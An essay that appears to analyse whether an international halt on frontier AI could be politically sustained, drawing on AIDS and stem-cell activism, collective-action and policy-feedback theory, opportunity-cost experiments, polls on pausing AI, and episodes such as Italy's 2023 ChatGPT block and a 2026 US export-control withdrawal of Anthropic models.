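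People with AIDS knew they could die waiting for a treatment, because most died within a few years of diagnosis, sooner than a new drug could pass through ordinary trials. Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in March 1987, the same month the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. ACT UP demanded faster FDA decisions and access to drugs still being tested. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested well over a hundred of them.

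Later that month the FDA announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. From 1989 thousands of patients received the next drug, ddI, outside the trials, and the agency approved it in 1991. At the end of 1992 the FDA adopted a general rule that let it approve drugs for serious diseases on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

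Drug companies also wanted faster approval, and the Reagan and Bush administrations favoured lighter regulation, so the activists' protests were probably not the only cause of the new rules. The rules helped less than many patients had hoped. Patients who took AZT or ddI alone benefited only for a time, and American deaths from AIDS did not fall sharply until combinations with newer drugs came into use in 1996. By 1994 some of the same activists were asking the FDA for larger trials, because quick approvals had left doctors unsure which drugs worked.

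AIDS was an extreme case, but organised patients seem to have had some influence for other diseases too. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. In a 2002 article, he found that the agency approved drugs sooner for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more news coverage.

### The stem cell campaign

The dispute over embryonic stem cells is closer to an AI halt, because the government restricted research rather than a finished drug. Scientists first isolated these cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body, from human embryos in 1998. Obtaining them destroyed the embryo, which many Americans considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Private companies and state governments could still pay for work on new ones.

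The limits soon produced a large campaign, even though no treatment made from these cells had reached human trials. Groups for people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries joined scientists and supporters such as the actors Christopher Reeve and Michael J. Fox. In California, a property developer named Robert Klein, whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71. The measure allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. In November 2004, 59% of voters approved it.

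The campaign had less success against the federal limits. Congress voted to loosen them in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills, and supporters of the bills lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The limits lasted seven and a half years, until President Obama lifted them in March 2009.

The campaign kept majority support despite slow medical results. The first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells began only in 2010. By 2020, California had paid for a great deal of research but had few approved treatments to show for it, and voters still agreed, by 51% to 49%, to borrow another $5.5 billion.

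### What patients under a halt might lack

ACT UP campaigned on a specific disease, and its members could ask for particular drugs and surround an agency's headquarters. Many of them were young, lived in the same few cities and already belonged to gay organisations. The losses from an AI halt, by contrast, would be spread across almost every disease. A woman with Alzheimer's could not know whether frontier AI would have found a treatment in time for her, or whether a promising drug would have failed in phase 3 anyway. If treatments remained scarce, she might blame drug companies, insurers or bad luck before a treaty limiting computing power.

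The stem cell campaign is a reason not to rely on this too much. Its supporters could name specific diseases and blame a president, even though the cures were still only hoped for. People would also know who was responsible for an AI halt, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to tell patients what more capable systems might have done for them. Carpenter's results suggest that money and publicity of this kind could matter.

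Californians could also fund the research themselves without changing federal policy. An international halt would leave no such alternative, so all of the pressure would be directed at the halt, though it might be weaker than in the stem cell case.

Patients who campaigned to resume frontier AI would also be asking everyone else to share the risk, which is a more difficult request than earlier campaigns made. An AIDS patient who took an untested drug risked mainly his own life, and opponents of stem cell research did not claim that it would kill them. Voters who still believed in the danger could sympathise with the patients and refuse. A campaign would have a better chance if patients could point to a particular treatment that the halt was delaying, or if most people no longer believed the danger was real.

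## Political theory: when unrealised gains produce organised pressure

ACT UP and the stem cell campaign each organised many people around a common interest. Most groups that large never organise, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. A successful campaign benefits everyone who wanted the change, including people who did nothing for it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. One member of a small group with large stakes may still gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, but nobody in a large group with small individual stakes does, even if the group's total gain is far greater.

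Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and raises the chance of ending a halt by a tenth of a percentage point. A company that expects to gain $10 billion from resuming would gain $10 million on average from the campaign, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. A household that earns $50,000 a year under the halt and misses one percentage point of annual growth would be earning about $2,500 a year less than it otherwise would after five years, and $17,500 less after thirty. Even if ending the halt closed that gap at once, the campaign would raise the household's expected annual income by only $2.50 in year five and $17.50 in year thirty. The household would therefore have little more reason to act in year thirty than in year five, even though the gap had grown sevenfold.

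If Olson is right, lobbying depends mainly on how many companies and other small groups have a great deal at stake, and much less on the total loss. Large groups sometimes organise, usually because members get a separate benefit for joining. Pierson (1993) gives an example in *When Effect Becomes Cause*: AARP, the lobby for older Americans, attracted members by selling them health insurance.

Voting takes far less effort than lobbying, so the public could still punish a government for a halt. But voters must first notice a bad outcome and then connect it with something politicians did. Pierson, who takes these two conditions from the political scientist Douglas Arnold, gives the example of a tariff. Producers can see what it does for their profits, while shoppers rarely blame trade policy for high prices. Voters under a halt would seldom even notice a bad outcome because, like the patients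 discussed above, they could not name what they had missed.

The design of a halt could slightly affect how much organised pressure forms against it. Pierson notes that tax breaks escape the yearly scrutiny that ordinary spending receives, which helps keep them off the political agenda. A treaty with no end date would have similar protection. If legislatures had to renew it every five years, opponents could plan their campaigns around each renewal date.

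### Not knowing who would gain

Even voters who think about the question may not know whether they would gain from ending a halt. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this uncertainty can protect an existing policy when most people would benefit from changing it. The paper's example applies to a halt with only the labels changed.

Imagine 100 voters. Forty of them, perhaps engineers and shareholders, know that ending the halt would gain them 10 each. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 10 and 40 would lose 10, perhaps because AI would take their jobs, but none of the 60 knows which. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, so each expects

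(1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10) = −3.3.

All 60 vote to keep the halt, and it survives by 60 votes to 40, even though ending it would have benefited 60 of the 100 voters and produced a net gain of 200. This can happen even if no voter is irrational or unusually afraid of risk.

The vote changes as people learn where they stand.

| What the 60 uncertain voters learn | Votes to end the halt | Votes to keep it |
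|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 |
| 11 of the 20 winners find out that they would gain | 51 | 49 |
| 21 of the 40 losers find out that they would lose | 79 | 21 |
| Everyone finds out | 60 | 40 |

Campaigners for ending the halt would therefore want to persuade particular groups, such as patients with one disease or workers in one trade, that they would gain. Identifying who would lose can work even better. Once 21 people know they would lose, the 39 voters who are still uncertain include 20 winners and 19 losers, so each expects a small gain and votes to end the halt. If it became clear that stronger AI would mostly replace accountants, for example, everyone else might worry less.

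Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters who reject a reform learn nothing about who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Voters who adopt a bad reform find out who loses and can repeal it. Starting a halt is also a reform, but voters would learn little from it. In the example, the same 60 people would have voted to start the halt, each expecting to be 3.3 better off, though only 40 of them would really benefit. Because the halt prevents the technology from arriving, the other 20 never discover their mistake, though they might learn something from existing models, from permitted narrow AI or from a country that stayed outside the treaty.

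The example leaves out the danger of AI. If every voter thought the danger outweighed a gain of 10, even the 40 known winners would vote to keep the halt. The halt would survive by 60 votes to 40 even if nobody feared AI, because the other 60 voters would still be unsure about their own jobs and incomes. Voters might also hesitate to end the halt because they might not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas they could restore a tariff.

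Lobbying weakens this protection. The 40 known winners stand to gain 400 in total, while the other 60 people expect to lose only 200. The winners could promise each of the 60 a payment of 4, which would turn an expected loss into a small expected gain, and still keep 4 each. But once the halt had ended, the 40 winners and the 20 others who had also gained would be a majority and could vote to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik make the same point about promises to compensate the losers from trade reform.

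Their theory also suggests when a protected policy might fall. They observe that large cuts in trade barriers have almost always come with an economic crisis or a change of political regime. In South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments imposed such cuts against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the cuts.

### How a halt would gain defenders

That change of heart is an example of policy feedback, in which a policy alters the politics that will decide its future. Pierson describes how a policy's benefits give people a reason to organise to defend it. American Civil War veterans, for instance, began to organise for better pensions after Congress had made the first ones more generous. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, also became a great political success after its adoption.

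Workers whom stronger AI would have replaced have the most obvious reason to defend a halt. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who feared for their jobs might keep even a temporary pause going. It also predicts that fear of a compute overhang would discourage governments from lifting the pause. Makers of permitted narrow AI might want protection from competition with more general systems, and inspectors' jobs would depend on the treaty.

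Some AI companies that oppose the halt might come to support it. The draft treaty's training limits would protect the owners of the best existing models from new rivals, though those owners would still compete with one another and with models that anyone can download. A company with a comfortable share of that market might prefer the halt to an expensive race it could lose.

People would also adapt to a halt. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, argues that people move into whatever work a new policy favours and then vote to keep the policy. Twenty years into a halt, many workers would have trained for careers that stronger AI might have eliminated. Pierson calls this commitment lock-in and illustrates it with pensions. American workers' contributions pay for people already retired, so a move to private savings would have made one generation pay for its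 parents' retirement as well as its own. Reagan could not attempt such a change, but Thatcher could go much further in Britain, where the equivalent scheme was younger and fewer people relied on it. Lock-in often leaves no visible conflict, because people stop treating the alternative as a real option.

But Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that new policies do not always win supporters. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 cut the number of Americans without health insurance by 9 to 12 million in the first year of its main provisions. Yet in March 2015, 47% of Americans opposed it and 40% favoured it, according to Oberlander and Weaver's *Unraveling from Within?* (2015). An accountant who kept her job during a halt would have even less reason to be grateful than someone who gained insurance, because she could not know that AI would have taken her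 job.

People might defend the halt only when they think it is about to end. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a credible threat to a policy draws attention to it and makes people afraid of losing what it gives them. A serious campaign to resume frontier AI development could therefore mobilise workers who had taken the halt for granted.

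### How a halt would create opponents and then weaken them

A policy can also create opposition to itself, which the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver call self-undermining feedback. This can happen when organised groups suffer unexpected losses, when politicians win votes by drawing attention to people's losses, or when someone develops an attractive alternative. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* likewise notes that policies sometimes provoke the backlash against them. Pierson gives the example of the wave of American regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which led companies that had previously lobbied separately to form joint organisations because it affected many industries at once.

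Oberlander and Weaver list conditions that make such feedback worse, and a new halt would meet several of them. The costs to AI companies would come quickly. Those companies are already organised and would probably all want the old rules back. The main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread over everyone, and few people would organise to defend it. An early campaign against the halt therefore seems very likely.

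It is less clear whether the campaign could last. With no stronger models to build, a developer would have to rely on its existing ones, turn to permitted narrow AI or close. Its researchers would retrain, and an engineer who was 30 when the halt began would be 60 after three decades. Shareholders would take their losses once, and later buyers would lose nothing from the halt because the share price would already reflect it. The companies with the most to gain from resuming in year thirty might not exist yet, so they could not lobby.

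Policies can weaken their opponents. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* finds that state laws against American public-sector unions caused large and lasting falls in the unions' membership and revenue, and made public employees less active in politics. Companies can also lose interest in reversing a policy, as Germany's nuclear operators did once they had begun dismantling their reactors.

There are reasons to expect organised pressure to decline more slowly in AI. Several of the largest developers belong to companies with other profitable businesses, which could pay for lobbyists indefinitely. Owners of unused AI chips would want to use them, so a compute overhang would sustain their interest in resuming, while a cap on chip production would let it fade. New investors might also back a campaign simply because the potential gains from resuming were so large.

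A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of decline. Suppose the companies' motive to lobby grows in proportion to the income gap, while their capacity to lobby shrinks at a steady rate d. Their pressure after T years is then proportional to

(e^(gT) − 1) × e^(−dT),

where g is the extra growth forgone. If g is one percentage point and capacity shrinks by 10% a year, pressure peaks after about ten years. By year thirty it has fallen to less than half its peak, although the income gap has more than tripled since then. If capacity shrinks by only 2% a year, pressure rises throughout the thirty years. The dividing line is about 4%. The formula leaves out the business that companies would lose on the first day, which would add to the early pressure, and nobody knows what the rate of decline would be.

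### Three courses that pressure could take

The theories lead to three different forecasts.

| Course of pressure | Why it might happen | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High at the start, then fading | Companies lose planned business at once, then adapt or shrink | Lobbying against a ban falls after a few years, and former opponents stop asking for repeal |
| Rising with the income gap | Growing losses draw in people who had not campaigned before | New groups form late, and costlier bans meet growing opposition without any triggering event |
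| Low until a shock | Few people notice the loss until something exposes it | Opinion and lobbying change little for years, then bans end soon after a crisis, a discovery or a change of government |

Olson's argument and the decline of AI companies both suggest that pressure to end the halt would peak early. A steady rise looks the least likely, since each household's reason to campaign stays small and voters cannot see the loss. It would need something to make the loss visible, perhaps patient groups funded by AI investors, or a foreign country that had kept developing AI and become richer.

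The argument that a shock could end a halt draws partly on the trade reforms Fernandez and Rodrik studied and partly on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's research into political attention. Governments can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policies to insiders until some event draws outsiders' attention. For a halt, that event might be a pandemic, a deep recession, evidence of a secret foreign AI programme or a convincing advance in alignment. Insiders often regain control when attention fades, so a shock in year twenty might fail to end the halt if no organised group remained to use it.

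Negative feedback by itself rarely ends a policy. In *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, Daugbjerg and Bazzan examine how it can lead governments to drop an instrument of environmental regulation. But Oberlander and Weaver stress that people harmed by a policy may have to wait for sympathetic politicians to take office, and that political systems with many vetoes can leave even serious problems unsolved. Studies of past bans should therefore assess the strength of the opposition separately from whether the ban ended.

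Quiet years are weak evidence, because pressure to end the halt may have peaked early and faded, or the shock that would trigger it may not have come yet. Lobbying records could help distinguish these cases by showing whether there was an early campaign and whether the groups behind it survived. Short interruptions of AI can show how strongly companies react at first, but they end too soon to show whether that reaction fades. Experiments can test whether people object to a forgone gain once somebody points it out, which they would have to do for pressure to rise steadily. Only long bans can show what happens to opponents over decades.

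Most of this research concerns countries with competitive elections and open lobbying. Fernandez and Rodrik say their argument does not depend on democracy, since a government that followed its middle-ranking interest groups would show the same bias. But Chinese companies could not campaign openly against a treaty their government supported, so outsiders might see little sign of pressure there. Chinese leaders who decided the halt was a mistake could also abandon it with less domestic resistance than an American president would face. China therefore seems more likely than the United States to leave suddenly after years without visible pressure.

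## Experiments and surveys: how people weigh gains they have never had

Pressure against a halt would rise steadily only if people resented going without things they had never had. Psychologists have studied a small version of this problem in shoppers, who often overlook what else their money could buy unless someone points it out. Researchers call this opportunity cost neglect.

### Reminding people what a choice gives up

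Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a DVD they wanted for $14.99. Half could choose not to buy it, and the other half had the same option worded as "keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The reminder cut the share who would buy from 75% to 55%. Similar reminders moved people towards cheaper products.

| Choice | Participants | Reminder | Chose the cheaper product without the reminder | With the reminder |
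|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPods for $399 or $299 | 196 people online | The cheaper one leaves you $100 in cash | 37% | 73% |
| Mugs for $10 or $3.99, with real money | 88 students | The cheaper one leaves you $6.01 to spend on something else | 40% | 60% |
| Phones $20 apart in price | 150 students | Students first listed other things they would like to buy for about $20 | 30% | 47% |

The iPod percentages leave out the roughly half of participants who would buy neither.

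Students' choices depended on how the price difference was described. When MBA students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one, 59% picked the cheaper one. That rose to 82% when its description included "leaving you $300", but telling students that they would have to spend $300 more for the better stereo made no significant difference. Even when Yale students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing, only 13% of those who got no reminder mentioned anything else the money could buy.

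A campaign against a halt might therefore gain more by naming things that people could have had than by quoting its cost per household.

Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Across 39 experiments with about 12,000 people, including those from 2009, a reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the alternative by about 1.5 on average. Without the 2009 experiments, the average was 1.3. An effect of that size would have cut the share of DVD buyers from 75% to about 69%, rather than to 55%. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects, so the early results probably exaggerated the problem.

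*Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) tested a choice closer to the decision about a halt. Its experiments involved 957 people, who were either members of the Swedish public or international experts on healthcare priorities. In the policy task, participants acted as policymakers and decided whether to fund a public health programme. They were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it if they had read that the money could pay for other health programmes. This reminder affected both experts and ordinary citizens. Persson and Tinghög could not reproduce the overall effect for private purchases, where young people bought less after a reminder but older people bought more. For other policies, an experiment on healthcare rationing found no effect, while one on criminal punishment found a large effect.

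In *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues report five large experiments in which they found no support for the idea that poor people, who have less money to spare, are more alert to what they are giving up. The households that would value extra income most may therefore be no quicker than others to notice that a halt had cost them some.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a law review article, argues that voters neglect the opportunity costs of public spending and regulation too, and so demand policies they would otherwise oppose. If that is true of a halt, some of its support would depend on people not thinking about the gains they are giving up. But the shoppers in these experiments knew they could keep their money, whereas the gains from frontier AI are uncertain. Supporters of the halt would also answer each reminder of those gains with one about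 the danger.

Concern for safety may discourage people from even considering what they give up for it. In SNS's *The psychology of opportunity costs* (2021), Tinghög observes that officials rarely discuss alternative uses of money openly when patient safety is at stake, and that fear of making a mistake often drives public decisions. The same habit would presumably help sustain a halt meant to prevent extinction for as long as people believed in the danger.

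Liad Weiss and Ran Kivetz argued in 2019 that people may instead overestimate opportunity costs when an outside constraint limits their choices. Citizens who felt that a treaty had been forced on them might imagine better AI than anyone would have built without it.

### Losing a tool and never getting a better one

People often demand more to give up something than they would have paid to get it. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a class at Cornell University. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25 to $2.75. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed many such studies in 2002 and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times what they would pay. Some economists think the gap arises because participants misunderstand the task. In 2005 Charles Plott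 and Kathryn Zeiler gave people practice and more careful instructions, and the gap for mugs disappeared.

If the gap is real, governments would meet much more resistance if they withdrew a model than if they prevented an equally large improvement to it. Nobody has measured what people would pay for AI that does not exist, but researchers have good estimates of what people would demand to give up the AI they have.

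Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From about 1,900 users' answers in March 2026, the paper estimates that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user only about $11, so a minority accounts for most of the total. Frequent users and people who used AI at work wanted more, and 12% refused even the highest offer. If the sample is representative of the country's 115 million users, that is about 14 million people.

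People are becoming less willing to give up generative AI tools. The median valuation rose from 52 cents in December 2024 to about $3 in July 2025. Nguyen's latest estimates, in *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total value to American users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. All of the increase since March came from growth in the number of users, as the value per user fell slightly.

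These estimates depend on what people say about a hypothetical offer. They may also be too low for a long withdrawal, because a year without AI could be more than twelve times as bad as a month. But some workers may want AI mainly because their colleagues have it, and they might mind less if everybody lost it.

The average of $124.50 a month comes to about $1,500 a year. If a halt lowered annual growth by one percentage point, a household on $50,000 would be missing more than that by the end of the third year. Yet withdrawing the models would probably cause a much larger protest than the lost growth, because users would know immediately what the government had taken from them, and millions would care a great deal. This is a strong political reason to let people keep existing models if they are safe enough. Users have also come to value the tools more, so a government that expected to withdraw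 them would face less resistance if it acted early.

A halt could still feel like a loss even if people kept the models they already have. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people judge gains and losses against what they recently expected, which can differ from what they own. Someone who was counting on a better chatbot every few months could therefore feel a loss, at least until those expectations faded. Whether the wider public would feel one depends largely on whether people expect large benefits from AI.

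### Does the public expect the gains?

In August 2026, Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff mostly the same questions about the future of AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

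The 39% excludes people who answered "don't know". According to Park's Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), between 12% and 21% of the public gave that answer, depending on the question. If they are included, only about a third of adults expected AI to reach that level. Many Americans would therefore not believe a campaigner who said that a halt had prevented great scientific discoveries.

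Beliefs can change quickly. The 39% rose to 44% when pollsters repeated the question in September. But Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap between staff and public to different experiences of AI. Anthropic's staff build and use frontier systems every day. During a halt, nobody would get that experience with new systems, so the public might never come to share the staff's expectations.

The public does expect some gains from AI. Anthropic also put people's answers about AI's abilities, its adoption and the time it saves into an economic model. *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the typical respondent's answers imply GDP in 2030 will be 10% higher than it would have been without AI. The model gives growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median adult and 17.1% for the median member of staff. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's own median forecast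 was only 2.5% a year.

The surveys differ in many ways, but people may well hold beliefs about AI that imply large gains without ever adding up those gains. A campaign against a halt could show people the total.

Anyone arguing to end a halt would still have to persuade people that they would share in the gains. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, in an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 American adults, people expected AI to expand the economy but not employment. Medical promises might work better. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%.

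### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

In a poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, listed by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. These answers reflect unease more than support for any policy.

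Pollsters have also found majority support for a pause. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. Verasight first told respondents that some experts had proposed the idea, which may have raised support, and did not mention any cost. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

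If a reminder of the cost lowered support as much as it did in Persson and Tinghög's health experiment, 57 to 61% of Verasight's respondents would still favour the pause. Two polls give some idea of how people respond when the question itself includes a cost.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fear of falling behind evidently did not sway most voters. But careful development is a much milder policy than a halt, and an international halt would bind China too. Voters might answer differently if they suspected China of cheating.

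The other poll, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The questions included the strongest objections to the options, including slower innovation.

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
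|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation is close to the support for a pause in the 2025 polls. This might mean that mentioning what people would give up makes little difference to their answers, but the questions and samples differ too much to be sure. A better test would ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention slower growth or later cures to only one half.

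The alternative on offer mattered more. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose safety standards instead. Support for banning local data centres fell less, from 57% when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

People who wanted to end a halt would therefore be wise to campaign for regulated development. They would only have to convince voters that safety standards would be enough, not that the forgone gains were enormous. That could be difficult, because 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Many voters seem to want both standards and proof of control, so their support for a halt might depend on whether they thought the standards could provide that proof.

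Nearly all of this evidence on AI comes from the United States, so it is of little use for judging opinion in China. It also comes from people who can see AI improving from month to month. American opinion has been fairly steady so far. In August 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll preferred to slow AI down, a slightly larger share than in the Ipsos poll of March 2026, though the questions differed.

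Nobody can extend that line to the twentieth year of a halt. The youngest voters by then would have been born after it began and would know of the danger only from older people. They might resent the rule for that reason, or they might give as little thought to frontier AI as the students gave to what else $300 could buy.

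## Interruptions of AI and postponed AI rules: what happened when AI was restrained

People answering polls about a pause have to imagine one. In three recent cases, a government or a company actually restrained AI for a few weeks, and there is some record of how people reacted. The cases differ in whether people lost a tool they were using or only had to wait for a new one.

| Episode | What people went without | Were they already using it? | Length |
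|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | The chatbot, for users in Italy | Yes, for months | Four weeks |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Its two newest models, worldwide | Yes, but only for three days | 19 days |
| Anthropic's training delay, from November 2026 | A model that did not exist yet | No | At least six weeks |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and its developer, OpenAI, cut off users in Italy the same day. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI added age checks and let users object to the company training models on their data. Almost nobody expected the block, so researchers could treat it as an experiment and compare Italians with people in nearby countries who kept their access.

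Two teams did this for programmers, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their results disagree.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. Their release rate then recovered. But releases are rare, and broader measures of the same programmers' activity did not change significantly.

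Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the four working days before the block with the four after it, for more than 36,000 users. It found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request) on a given day. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, but they can't rule out that it had simply been distracting them.

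*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over a much longer period, following about 88,000 users from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. During the block, Italians' output fell by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Beginners' output fell most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

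Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effect, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, though the teams also measured output differently and used different comparison countries. The 6.4% figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a block that lasts weeks. It is still a modest loss for a profession that seemed especially likely to benefit from ChatGPT.

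One reason is that Italians had alternatives. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day. Over the week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. Users could not get around a halt on training this way, because there would be no better model to connect to unless someone trained one secretly or outside the treaty.

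Investors appear to have reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with. They matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and estimated that the most exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones during the block. Smaller and newer companies did worst. The losses did not notably reverse in the two months after ChatGPT came back.

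A month without a chatbot can't explain a fall of 9%, because a company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared years of stricter European rules, or something else must have hurt these shares at the same time. The lack of a recovery fits both explanations. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal, is mainly about financial analysts, who issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the block. The 9% figure isn't in its abstract, so it deserves some caution.

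The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that large established companies may have gained a little from the block because it held back smaller rivals. If so, even a sudden loss of AI did not give all businesses a reason to oppose the regulator.

The best-known political complaint came within days of the block from Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister. He said that young people and companies were using ChatGPT for work, and that without it Italy would "have a gap compared to all other European countries". He was objecting both to a loss users had already suffered and to the risk of Italy falling behind. But the regulator lifted the block when OpenAI met its conditions, and there is little sign that public anger forced the decision.

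### The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

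The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors (Fortune, 2026), had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Several groups objected for different reasons.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that other public models could find the same software flaws and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected to the process, pointing out that a presidential order issued that month had expressly ruled out mandatory approval of new models.

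SC Media reported that a group of cybersecurity professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wrote to the government that weekend asking it to lift the controls. The chief executive of one security company told the outlet that the rules would restrict defenders but not attackers.

Others in the industry worried about exports. One source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off.

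These objectors talked about security, sales and fair procedure. They did not make slower growth or delayed cures a main argument, though these account for most of the forgone gain in economic models of a halt. Perhaps 19 days was too short for either to matter. It may also be that only people with a specific professional interest organise within a weekend.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the losses. Weiss Ratings, an investment newsletter, argues that customers could not have become dependent on the models after three days of access, and that Anthropic's revenue figures, issued about two and a half months apart, cannot isolate the effect of the withdrawal. Fable 5 was also expensive, which the programmer Simon Willison thinks made it less popular. He discusses card-spending data for July, after the model's return, in which the older Opus 4.8 took 28% of business spending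 on Anthropic's models.

The available numbers are forecasts of what the withdrawal might do to Anthropic's value. A funding round shortly before the withdrawal had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). While the ban was in force, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put Anthropic's value 90 days later at about $627 billion in a bad case. After the government lifted the ban, it raised that figure to about $720 billion. Its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch thought that lifting the ban had reversed half to three-quarters of the damage to its bad-case forecast, and that some would remain because the government could use the same power again.

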